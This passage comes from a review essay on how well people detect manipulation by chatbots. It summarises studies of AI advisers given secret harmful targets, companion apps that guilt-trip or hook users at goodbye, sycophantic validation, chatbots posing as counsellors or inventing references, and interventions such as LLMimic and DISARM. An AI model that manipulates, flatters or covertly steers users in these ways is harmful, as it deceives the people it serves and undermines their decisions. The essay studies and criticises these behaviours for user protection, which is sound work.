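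Whether people recognised manipulation also seems to have depended on whether they thought the behaviour was deliberate. Several hesitated because they were unsure that it was, or assumed that this was how chatbots work. When the chatbot posed as a counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible and eight held the chatbot responsible. When it invented references, 13 blamed the chatbot and 11 blamed the company. Shi and colleagues' definition does not require intent, so users who excuse an answer as a technical fault may be using a narrower concept of manipulation.

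Some of those who objected had a plan, such as checking other sources or telling the chatbot that they did not want to buy anything. Others thought nothing could be done. One pointed out that users can't avoid political steering "if they don't even realize it's happening". This isn't evidence that participants would actually resist manipulation, because they were reading prepared answers to somebody else's questions and had no purchase or medical decision of their own at stake. People may be less suspicious when they discuss their own affairs. Cheng (2025) found that people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict in their lives rated its answers as higher in quality and trusted it more.

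### How far the counts can be trusted

Seeing the answers in pairs probably made the tactics easier to recognise. One participant at first found the chatbot's praise for stopping medication "heart-warming". After reading the more responsible answer, she wondered whether the user might be making a mistake and felt deceived by the first answer. In ordinary use, she would have seen only the praise unless she had asked for a second answer.

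Shi and colleagues do not report how often participants called a neutral answer manipulative, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. That rate could change both the ranking of the tactics and the overall estimate of how well people detect manipulation. The Amazon answer was recognised by 31 of 34 people, which corresponds to a z of 1.35. If three people had also flagged the neutral sleep advice, d′ would be 1.35 − (−1.35), or 2.70. If 17 had flagged it, d′ would be 1.35. The flattery, which half of the participants recognised, would also have a d′ of 1.35 if three people had flagged its neutral counterpart. Seventeen false alarms about plain sleep advice are unlikely, but after a few scenarios participants may well have worked out that one answer in every pair was supposed to be bad. Somebody who then picked one at random would be right half the time, about as often as participants flagged the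 flattery and the paywalled summary.

Each tactic also appeared in only one scenario, and some scenarios were much worse than others. Sexual role-play with a child is an extremely blatant form of simulated intimacy. A companion app that tells a lonely adult it missed him uses the same tactic, but there is no reason to expect 31 of 34 people to flag it. Brand favouritism could also be subtler than a list of Amazon products, for example if a chatbot always mentioned one manufacturer first. The counts rank only eleven particular answers, so different examples could put the tactics in another order.

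The examples may be more blatant than is typical, because some of them came from incident reports in public databases. An incident is reported only if somebody notices it, so the list will contain too little of the manipulation that goes unnoticed.

The lowest scores are also hard to interpret, because some of the answers may not be manipulative at all. Summarising a paywalled article without making the source clear may infringe copyright and makes the information harder to check, but it does not obviously bypass anyone's reasoning. Neither does a long answer about a coding error. Some of the 19 people (out of 34) who did not flag the paywalled summary may have understood what the chatbot was doing but disagreed with the researchers that it was manipulation. Low recognition of flattery is more worrying, because people who missed it often took the praise as sincere.

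The sample also limits the results. Of the 34 participants, 22 had at least a bachelor's degree, and many of the rest were evidently students. Several were studying computer science or human-computer interaction. Young, educated people did slightly better at spotting dark patterns on websites, so the general public might do worse with chatbots, although nobody has shown this. Some participants also struggled with unfamiliar subjects such as US election rules, even after the interviewers explained them.

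### What experts list and what users raise

Shi and colleagues chose the tactics that users reacted to, whereas an interview can leave more room for people to raise their own concerns. In *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Cooney and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 people about the ethics of conversational interfaces, which include voice assistants such as Alexa as well as chatbots. Nine were researchers in the field, eight developed such systems for a living, and ten used one at least once a week. Each interview began with the participant's general experience, then drew on five characteristics of dark patterns that researchers had already defined, the same five that social media users had rated on screenshots.

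Mildner and colleagues constructed five themes from the answers of all three groups: trust and privacy, guidance through an interaction, human-like behaviour, inclusivity and diversity, and setting expectations. Privacy and human-likeness are also prominent in Shi and colleagues' study, and expectations are involved whenever a chatbot poses as an expert. Inclusivity has no counterpart among the eleven tactics. A voice assistant that understands some accents poorly is unfair but not manipulative. Because the themes combine the three groups' answers, users and experts may have worried about different things within the same theme.

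The Center for Democracy and Technology's list is much longer. Joshi and colleagues reviewed the existing literature on dark patterns across many technologies, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and arrived at 37 in five areas. They did not survey users, and they describe the effects on people as hypothetical. Their examples come from media reports, existing platforms and their own exploratory prompts, which they warn may not produce the same answer twice. Set against the reactions of Shi and colleagues' participants, the five areas look like this:

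| Area in the expert list | Examples | Reactions of Shi and colleagues' participants |
|---|---|---|
| Data and memory | Data sharing by default, coercive consent, obstacles to deleting an account | Objected to prying questions and profiling; the study did not cover defaults or deletion |
| Misleading information | Posing as a therapist, inventing facts, sycophancy | 29 of 34 recognised the false counsellor; some welcomed the sycophantic praise |
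| Engagement | Prolonging conversations, gamification | 19 of 34 recognised padding, often because it wasted their time; the study did not cover gamification |
| Social and emotional connection | Emotional language, simulated vulnerability | 31 of 34 recognised the sexualised persona; some found a chatbot's warmth or curiosity pleasant |
| Selling | Sales pressure, bait-and-switch, unclear advertising | 31 of 34 recognised the product recommendations; the study did not cover bait-and-switch |

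Users and experts agree most about false credentials, advertising and intrusions into privacy, and least about warmth. Joshi and colleagues are concerned that chatbots encourage emotional attachment by default, which companies can exploit for data or money, while some users regard a friendly chatbot as a better product. The experts partly allow for this view by distinguishing patterns that are probably harmful from those that people may reasonably want with the right safeguards. They recommend that simulated emotion stay off unless users switch it on.

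Many of the patterns that Shi and colleagues did not test appear in the app around the chatbot, not in its answers. Consent screens, privacy defaults and account deletion work much as they do on other websites, so the older results, including most people's failure to notice the manipulation on the account-closing page, are probably a better guide to how people perceive them.

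## What people notice while a chatbot is steering them

The participants who read Shi and colleagues' prepared answers had little to do except judge them. People in their own conversations with a chatbot give most of their attention to the question they want to settle. The shopper with the new washing machine, for example, wants to know whether to spend €180. When she reads about the flooded kitchen, she thinks about her own kitchen floor, and she would have to turn her attention away from it to wonder why the chatbot mentioned the flood.

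Unlike Shi and colleagues' participants, she also has no second answer to compare with the first, so nothing draws her attention to the guarantee the chatbot left out.

Researchers usually ask about manipulation after the conversation, because asking during it would put people on their guard. By then, a shopper who was offered a warranty has already decided whether to buy it. She may have forgotten a brief doubt, or may prefer to think she decided sensibly. Most measurements of felt manipulation therefore record what people remember feeling.

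### Advice with a hidden objective

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, compared a neutral AI adviser with two manipulative ones in a randomised trial with 233 people. Each participant played a user with a written request and four options. For 116 people, the requests concerned purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop). For the other 117, they concerned low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. One option always suited the user best. For purchases, the other three were a suspiciously cheap product that was hard to verify, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but recurring fees. For personal problems, they were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

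Participants rated the four options from 1 to 10, discussed them with an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had the participant's scores on a short personality test. Sabour and colleagues instructed the neutral agent to give unbiased help. They gave the manipulative agent one of the harmful options as a secret target, and a points system that awarded 100 points for steering the user to the target, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third agent had the same target and points, plus a list of eleven psychological tactics, including flattery, false urgency and guilt-tripping.

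In the results below, the shifts are shares of decisions (three per person) and the other rows are shares of people.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shifted towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
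| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Shifted towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned an ulterior motive | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

A hidden objective raised the share of harmful shifts by 33 percentage points for purchases and by about 30 for emotional problems. The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 62.3 percent with a hidden objective and 35.8 percent without one. Moves from one harmful option to another also count as harmful shifts, so the neutral agent's 28 percent rate of harmful shifts doesn't mean it talked that many people out of the best choice.

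The list of tactics made no further difference to these shifts, but it may have made the agent's manipulation easier to detect. Of the 38 people who discussed purchases with the agent that had the list, 11 mentioned an ulterior motive, compared with 5 of the 38 whose agent had only the objective, though this difference could be due to chance. The agent with the list used mostly pleasant tactics. When it discussed purchases, 30 percent of its replies tied the target to pleasant feelings and only 2 percent used guilt. This fits with Shi and colleagues' finding that half of their participants missed flattery.

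Sabour and colleagues conclude from the helpfulness figures that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. The figures, which come from the researchers' own classification of written answers as "helpful" or "not helpful", only partly support this conclusion. For purchases, the drop from 97.5 to 78.9 percent was statistically significant, so some people did react to something. A person can also find an agent helpful and still suspect it of pushing a product. The more detailed ratings do point towards unawareness, since the three agents did not differ reliably in either domain on ten-point scales for personalisation, soundness and informativeness.

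The number of participants who mentioned ulterior motives probably understates how many were suspicious, because the researchers didn't ask about suspicion. They asked an open question about overall impressions and looked for signs of suspicion in the answers. Participants with mild doubts may not have thought them worth mentioning, or may have blamed an odd recommendation on the chatbot's incompetence. Those who had just taken the advice also had a reason not to admit they found it suspicious.

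However, unprompted remarks produce few false alarms. Across both domains, 1 of the 79 people with the neutral agent voiced suspicion, compared with 8 of the 75 whose agent had a hidden objective and 15 of the 79 whose agent also had the tactics. These counts give d′ values of about 1.0 and 1.4, higher than the 0.7 for social media screenshots, although the great majority of people said nothing. The values are fragile, since three false alarms instead of one would lower them to about 0.5 and 0.9. Still, people who rarely speak up may be fairly good at telling honest advice from manipulative advice.

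The participants were spending an invented user's money and knew they were in an experiment, so their task fell somewhere between judging an example and judging their own conversation. People might be more careful with their own savings, or more trusting with a chatbot they use every day.

### Stronger manipulation

If stronger manipulation is also easier to notice, people have some natural protection against the worst of it. Testing this requires an experiment that varies the strength of the manipulation and measures both what people do and what they notice. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) did half of this in *When LLMs Manipulate*. They gave 120 people twelve tasks each. In each task, a chatbot's answer appealed to authority, to urgency and fear, to what other people do, or to altruism, or it contained no manipulative framing.

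A program produced the manipulative versions by searching for wording with the greatest expected persuasive strength, with penalties for changing the meaning and for sounding unnatural. The researchers then computed a "manipulation coefficient" between 0 and 1 from the size of the gradient (the rate of change that such a program follows as it improves a text) in a numerical space that represents meaning. Coefficients below 0.33 counted as low intensity and those of 0.66 or more as high. No human rater checked whether the "high" answers seemed more manipulative than the "low" ones.

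Asif and colleagues summarised each participant's reaction in a Behavioral Vulnerability Index:

BVI = α₁C + α₂(1 − T) + α₃E

C is compliance with the chatbot's suggestion, T is "trust calibration" and E is emotional reactivity. The index was 0.22 for neutral answers. It rose for appeals to authority from 0.41 at low intensity to 0.58 at medium and 0.74 at high. Appeals to altruism had the weakest effect, but their index also rose steadily with intensity, from 0.29 to 0.63.

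I would not rely much on this apparently clear dose-response relationship because the paper does not report the weights α. Without them, readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from people following the advice.

The trust term, T, is also puzzling because the appendix describes it as the change in a person's trust in AI, which would make someone whose trust rose count as less vulnerable. The correlation between intensity and the index is reported as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another.

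Asif and colleagues recorded decisions, response times, confidence, emotions and trust, but they report no rating of perceived manipulation, such as whether participants found the high-intensity answers pushy. Asking one more question after each task would have shown whether suspicion rises with the effect.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and most of them earn more when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these chatbots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the chatbot's reply.

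The share of manipulative replies ranged from 13.5 percent on Chai to 59 percent on PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none. The paper's headline average of 37 percent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31 percent.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with an ordinary goodbye or with one of five tactics from the apps, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last two columns below cover only people who wrote back, about 50 for each tactic.

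| Jessie's reply | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent | Reacted negatively | Continued out of curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | – | – |
| Hook: has "one more thing" to say | 98 | 3.60 | 4.1% | 100% |
| Restraint: grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.59 | 32.6% | 13.0% |
| Pressure: complains of getting no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 10.9% | 23.9% |
| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 6.4% | 10.6% |
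| Neglect: "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.93 | 20.8% | 2.1% |

Every tactic prolonged the chat. Statistical analysis linked the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. Anger led people to send more messages and words without staying measurably longer, which would fit a short complaint. Replies such as "Are you threatening me?" also counted as engagement. Of those who wrote back, 75 percent repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 percent were polite about it. When the chatbot Jessie role-played grabbing one person by the arm, that person offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

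In a final experiment that measured perceived manipulation directly, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics that prolonged chats also made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to quit the app or speak badly of it. Coercive or needy language provoked the strongest reactions. The hook kept people chatting longest and drew almost no open objections, while the needy reply kept them for the shortest time of the five tactics and annoyed a fifth of those who answered. Restraint ranked high both for keeping people chatting and for provoking objections, so how well a tactic worked did not reliably match how much people resented it.

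The researchers who classified the replies counted both the hook and the grabbed arm as emotional manipulation. But the hook probably feels like ordinary conversation to a user who asks what the "one more thing" is, so it is the better example if manipulation has to be hidden.

The experiment has two limits. The reaction figures leave out people who found Jessie's reply so unpleasant that they left at once. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, after 15 minutes with a chatbot they had never used before. De Freitas and colleagues did not expect much guilt under those conditions, but a user who has confided in the same companion for a year might well feel some.

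### Influence that people welcome

Most people don't want a chatbot to pressure them, but many enjoy hearing that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), apparently the preprint of a study that later appeared in *Science*, describes experiments in which people received advice about personal conflicts from a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic one became less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated it higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

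An exploratory analysis suggests how this could go unnoticed. The sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and that person's perspective significantly less often. A user who is angry with her sister is unlikely to notice that her sister's point of view is missing, for much the same reason that the shopper does not notice the missing guarantee.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin accepts that the *Science* study is well designed to compare more and less sycophantic AI, but objects to the conclusion that sycophantic chatbots are harmful, because that depends on what people would have done without them. The study found that chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, but the humans were advice columnists and strangers on Reddit. Most people in a quarrel would talk to a spouse or a friend, who may be just as quick to take their side. In one experiment,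 the researchers also told the non-sycophantic chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Tappin's argument is about harm, but the choice of comparison also affects the ratings. Preferring a supportive chatbot to one instructed to condemn users is only weak evidence that people like flattery. A chatbot that criticised users only when they deserved it would be a fairer comparison. We also can't tell from high ratings whether people recognised the flattery and liked it anyway, as some of Shi and colleagues' participants did.

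In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked about sycophancy directly. Their participants debated a controversial topic, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS, with a chatbot set to argue the opposite side. The standard chatbot had no information about the participant, while the personalised one had their demographic details, a short self-description and their opinions. A control group read a fixed statement. The final analysis included 84 people with the standard chatbot and 82 with the personalised one.

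The chatbots' positions shifted more than the participants' did. On a five-point scale of agreement, the standard chatbot moved by an average of 1.19 points and the personalised one by 1.48, mostly towards the participant. Participants' own opinions moved by 0.87 points with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one, not reliably more than the 0.75 in the control group. Yet participants' ratings of how sycophantic the chatbot had been, on a scale from 1 to 9, did not differ significantly between the two versions, averaging 4.60 for the standard one and 4.39 for the personalised one.

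Jiang and colleagues take this to mean that more than half of participants noticed sycophantic tendencies, because at least half gave a rating of 5 or higher. But 5 was the neutral point, so some of them may have had no view either way. The study also had no comparison chatbot that held its ground, so it is hard to know what a rating of 4.5 means. Participants may also have seen the same behaviour and judged it differently, since a chatbot that concedes a point seems reasonable to someone who thinks they have just argued it well.

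Participants noticed some of the chatbot's movement toward their view but seem to have underestimated it. With the standard chatbot, the measured gap between the two sides narrowed by 1.77 points out of a possible 4, or 44 percent of the scale, after allowing for the control group. On the nine-point scale for perceived similarity, participants saw it narrow by 2.32 points out of a possible 8, or 29 percent. For the personalised chatbot, the measured change was 48 percent and the perceived change 36 percent. The comparison is rough because the scales measure slightly different things.

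### Approval in real conversations

In experiments, researchers choose what people discuss, whereas *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The study came largely from Anthropic, which makes Claude. It concerns "disempowerment", which overlaps with manipulation but can occur without a manipulator. A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could distort the user's picture of reality, if the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, or if the user lets it make or carry out decisions that depend on personal values.

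Claude models screened the conversations and rated them from "none" to "severe". In a validation set, more than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's. Severe potential for distorting reality, the most common severe type, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any type was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8 percent.

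The most common way of distorting reality was sycophantic validation. In one group of conversations, the AI treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that the user was the victim of a conspiracy, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users typically sought this validation and built on it. Other users had the AI write the exact wording of their romantic messages, including the emojis, and tell them how many hours to wait before replying.

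Sharma and colleagues also examined how users rated such exchanges, using a separate set of conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had given feedback. Exchanges that an automated rater flagged as having moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, for all three types.

The pattern doesn't show that people liked these exchanges because they were disempowering. Only some users give feedback, and someone who has just had a sympathetic talk about a break-up may be more likely to do so than someone who asked about a spreadsheet bug. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that people may sometimes want to defer to somebody. A person who knowingly lets a chatbot write a difficult message has not obviously been manipulated.

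Some users did come to regret sending messages that the AI had drafted, and came back to write things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Sharma and colleagues found signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, and had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent. They think both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never go back to tell it.

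Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which stands in for human judges when developers train a chatbot. Although its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential.

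## Whether expertise, training and warnings make people less vulnerable

If people often miss manipulation, an obvious remedy is to teach them about it. This could help them recognise manipulation, make them feel less vulnerable, or reduce its influence on them. Any of these effects can occur without the others.

Suppose the shopper with the new washing machine takes an evening course on sales tactics before she talks to the warranty chatbot. She recognises the story about the flooded kitchen at once. She rates the chatbot's likelihood of manipulating her at 2 out of 7, where a month earlier she would have said 5. She still buys the warranty, because the course covered only what sellers say and she doesn't know about the two-year guarantee. Her new confidence may even have cost her money if it stopped her from checking.

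People generally think that the media and advertising influence others more than themselves, a tendency the sociologist W. Phillips Davison named the third-person effect in 1983. The UK participants who worried more about people in general than about themselves showed this effect, and those who spotted more dark patterns also felt slightly less vulnerable. Any particular person may be right about this, as a web designer may be harder to fool than her neighbours. But if 80 percent of a representative group say that they are less easily influenced than its typical member, at least 30 percent of the group must be mistaken.

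Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994) explains how knowledge could protect people. Over the years, people learn how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them. When they recognise a tactic, its meaning changes for them, and they may see a compliment as part of a sales pitch. They then decide how to respond, also using what they know about the product and the seller. Friestad and Wright call this coping. It doesn't have to mean resisting, because someone who recognises a sales pitch may still want the product.

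On this model, knowledge helps only if people apply it at the right moment. A shopper who learned about persuasion from television adverts may not think of what she learned when a polite AI assistant praises her for planning ahead.

### Learning from being fooled

In *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002), Brad Sagarin, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tried to teach this kind of knowledge by training students to tell legitimate from illegitimate uses of authority in advertisements. A legitimate authority has real expertise in the product, unlike, for example, an actor dressed as an expert. In the first of three experiments, the training made advertisements with illegitimate authorities less persuasive and those with legitimate authorities more persuasive. In the second, the resistance extended to new examples, lasted beyond the training session and appeared outside the laboratory.

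In the third experiment, Sagarin and colleagues compared ways of convincing students that the lesson applied to them. They simply told some students that they were vulnerable. They had others judge an advertisement with a fake expert, then pointed out that anyone who had found it convincing had been fooled. This demonstration produced the strongest resistance. The researchers concluded that to resist an appeal, people need to see it as unfairly manipulative and accept that it could work on them. *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement* (Coutinho and Sagarin, 2007) later applied the same approach to illegitimate scarcity tactics.

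The first experiment is especially useful because it included honest advertisements as well as dishonest ones. Students' judgements of the two kinds moved in opposite directions, as one would expect if they had learned to tell them apart. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have marked down both.

A related idea is inoculation, which *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) traces to the psychologist William McGuire's work in the 1960s. Like a vaccine, a weak version of an argument prepares people to resist a stronger one later. In *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, Komissarov (2026) proposes teaching people about AI this way, arguing that a student who has been fooled by a chatbot's invented reference will be more careful than one who has only heard that chatbots invent references. That fits Sagarin's third experiment, but Komissarov calls the idea untested for AI,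 and his only evidence is informal observations from his own courses.

He also describes a large field experiment that showed 90-second inoculation videos to about 5.4 million YouTube users. Viewers became better at identifying manipulative content, but this doesn't establish that they became less vulnerable to it.

### Playing the part of a language model

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested whether a lesson about AI changes what people do. They randomly assigned 274 US adults to watch an 11-minute video on the history of AI or to play LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which players act as a language model in training. Players predict the next word, then imitate example answers, and finally choose between two acceptable answers according to a reward. Their score changes with every choice. The tutorial also covers persuasion directly, with examples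 of manipulative language, an exercise in writing persuasive messages about losing weight, and a demonstration of emotional appeals and personalisation.

Participants then talked to one of three chatbots running on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a specific cause, and the third helped them book a hotel in New York while promoting certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew no real money would change hands, but the researchers asked them to act as if it would.

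| Chatbot's aim | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after LLMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Charity donation | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) |
| Money for no specific cause | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) |
| Booking a promoted hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) |

After adjusting for participants' backgrounds, Fan and colleagues estimate that LLMimic reduced the odds of being persuaded (the number of people persuaded divided by the number not persuaded) by 42 percent. The odds ratio was 0.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.96. The upper end is close to 1, which would mean no effect. The unadjusted totals in the table give a p-value of about 0.06. This is encouraging evidence that a short lesson can help, but the study needs repeating with more people.

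LLMimic seems to have reduced influence without making people feel less vulnerable. Before using the chatbot, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they notice when AI influences their everyday decisions, and that they can prevent such influence. The average rating for noticing was 5.53 after LLMimic and 5.42 after the video. For preventing, the averages were 5.50 and 5.37. Neither difference was statistically significant.

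Both groups were quite confident, and more than half of the people in the video group then did what the chatbot was steering them towards. Someone may give to a children's charity for good reasons, so this doesn't prove they were wrong about themselves. But their general confidence is a poor guide to how they will respond to a particular chatbot.

LLMimic raised people's overall ratings of their own AI literacy, but these ratings did not predict who was persuaded, possibly because they partly measure confidence. Players rated their ability to choose tools to program an AI higher than the video group did (4.85 against 4.10), although the tutorial's exercises only had them predict words and pick answers.

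#### Resistance to good causes

With the LLMimic tutorial, the share of people persuaded fell by 6 to 7 percentage points for both the charity's appeal and the chatbot that sought money for nothing, and by 15 points for the hotels. The groups were too small for any of these three differences to be reliable on its own. If LLMimic had taught people to recognise manipulation, it should have protected them from the chatbot but had little effect on the charity's appeal. Fan and colleagues accept that the tutorial seems to build a general resistance that does not separate manipulative from legitimate persuasion.

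The LLMimic paper also interprets one result as a sign of discernment: players who met the hotel chatbot rated it higher for truthfulness and social responsibility than the video group did. But the "truthfulness" rating measured whether people felt they had enough information to make an informed decision, and the "social responsibility" rating measured their attitude to AI persuasion in general, so neither measured whether people thought this chatbot was honest or responsible.

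The amounts people agreed to pay are slightly better evidence. Among those who paid, LLMimic players gave the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 in the video group. They gave the chatbot that had no cause an average of $43, compared with $61, but this second comparison includes only 11 people from each group.

### Education and professional experience

A 15-minute tutorial can't show the effect of years of study or work, but Fan and colleagues also asked participants to rate their expertise in AI on a seven-step scale, from having only heard of AI to being an AI researcher. Each step up was associated with slightly lower odds of being persuaded. The odds ratio was 0.90 (confidence interval 0.67 to 1.20) in one model and 0.85 (0.61 to 1.16) in another that also accounted for which chatbot participants talked to. Both intervals include 1, so the true odds could rise or fall with expertise.

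Expertise may still make people less vulnerable. If the estimate of 0.85 were exactly right, someone three steps higher on the scale would have odds about 39 percent lower, which would matter. But the study could not measure the relation precisely, and it had almost no experts. Two-thirds of participants used AI casually or for light tasks such as help with writing, and only two described themselves as a professional AI engineer or an AI researcher.

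Experience of persuading others was more clearly related to the outcome, but unexpectedly, participants with more of it were more likely to be persuaded. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how often their work or study involved negotiation, marketing, sales or similar tasks. Each extra point was associated with 22 to 26 percent higher odds of being persuaded, depending on the model, and both confidence intervals excluded 1. People who sell things for a living may be more sympathetic to a pitch, or more used to spending money. This is a correlation, so it does not show that such work makes people more vulnerable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that knowing the tricks makes professionals immune. Participants who correctly identified logic, emotion and credibility as the three most common means of persuasion were not reliably harder to persuade either.

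Formal education may offer some protection. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, offered US adults a dubious data protection and identity theft plan. A control group saw a plain offer, while others saw a version with mild dark patterns or one with aggressive dark patterns. Strahilevitz (2022) later presented the acceptance rates with and without an adjustment that counts people who left the experiment as having declined:

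| Version of the offer | Accepted, among those who finished | Accepted, counting drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

Less-educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns than well-educated ones. In the UK survey, less-educated participants also spotted fewer dark patterns, but this doesn't show that better recognition explains the difference in susceptibility. Education is also correlated with income and experience reading contracts, either of which could help someone turn down a bad offer.

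The aggressive version sold the most plans, but it provoked a backlash that the mild version did not. The gap between 42 and 37 percent implies that roughly one person in eight left partway through. Leaving was one way to resist, and counting acceptances only among those who stayed would have missed it. The mild version more than doubled acceptance without making people as angry, so they had less to alert them that something was wrong.

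Sagarin, Luguri and Fan and their colleagues ran their experiments on students or the general public, so the results don't show whether interface designers, security professionals or AI specialists are less vulnerable than other people or only feel less vulnerable. The annotators who searched car software for MohajerAnsari and colleagues had such backgrounds, but nobody tested whether the designs worked on them. A proper test would ask specialists and other people how vulnerable they felt, then present both groups with the same offer without telling them its purpose. *Dark Patterns to Nudge Them All* (Schilling and Sergeeva, 2026) reports that little is known about what makes even ordinary shoppers more or less vulnerable.

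### Warnings during a conversation

People have to remember their training while thinking about something else, whereas a warning can appear when it is needed. The wording of the warning matters, however. Fan and colleagues cite an experiment by Isabel Gallegos and others in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Such a label identifies the source, but the reader still has to work out whether anything is wrong with the message.

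Telling people about an adviser's motives can backfire. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. The paper's interface, DISARM, therefore names the tactic as well as the motive and explains how the tactic may be influencing the reader.

They developed it with 12 volunteers. One said the labels in an early version named "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The volunteers found a permanent side panel listing every tactic overwhelming and rarely used it. The first chatbot was also so pushy that many recognised the manipulation without help, so the labels added little. The researchers removed the panel and made the chatbot subtler.

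In the main experiment, 488 US adults each chose a question on which they had low confidence and low belief in a particular statement. They then sent seven to ten messages to a chatbot that secretly steered them towards a harmful goal. For instance, it might push somebody who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. Half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. For the others, DISARM interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then tagged replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a tag highlighted the relevant words, named the tactic and described the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary showed a running count of the tactics.

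| Measure after the conversation | Ordinary chat | Chat with DISARM |
|---|---|---|
| Belief shift towards the hidden goal (100-point scale) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Increase in confidence (100-point scale) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (out of 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Advice was biased (out of 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

People with DISARM moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal. After adjusting for differences between topics, the gap between the groups was 12.1 points (confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3). This is much firmer evidence than LLMimic's result. Without the labels, people rated the chatbot fairly high on good intentions even though it moved their beliefs by 15 points, so a low rating of felt manipulation would again have been misleading.

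DISARM also lowered ratings of how ethical the chatbot was by 0.85 standard deviations. It lowered people's intentions to act on the advice by less (0.52 standard deviations), so some people who thought worse of the chatbot may still have intended to follow its advice.

The size of the protection is uncertain. No group talked to an honest chatbot, so it is unclear how far an ordinary conversation would have moved people on a question they felt unsure about. Participants with DISARM had read an official notice that the chatbot might be manipulating them, and some may have kept their original rating because they guessed the researchers wanted them to. The experiment tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together in a single session, so it cannot show which helped or whether people would start to ignore them after a month.

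#### How people responded to the labels

The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages that participants in the DISARM group wrote. In 40.5 percent of the messages, people continued the conversation without resistance. They disputed the chatbot's claims in 28.4 percent and tried to redirect it in 24.0 percent, for example by asking for other options. They challenged its motives in only 4.6 percent.

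Someone who has recognised manipulation may therefore write much like someone who has not. A person who replies "what are the other ways?" may have recognised the manipulation or may just want more options. Participants who resisted less tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal (a correlation of 0.28), but this doesn't show that resisting protects people, because those who were hard to persuade from the start would probably have argued more.

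#### Trust in AI generally

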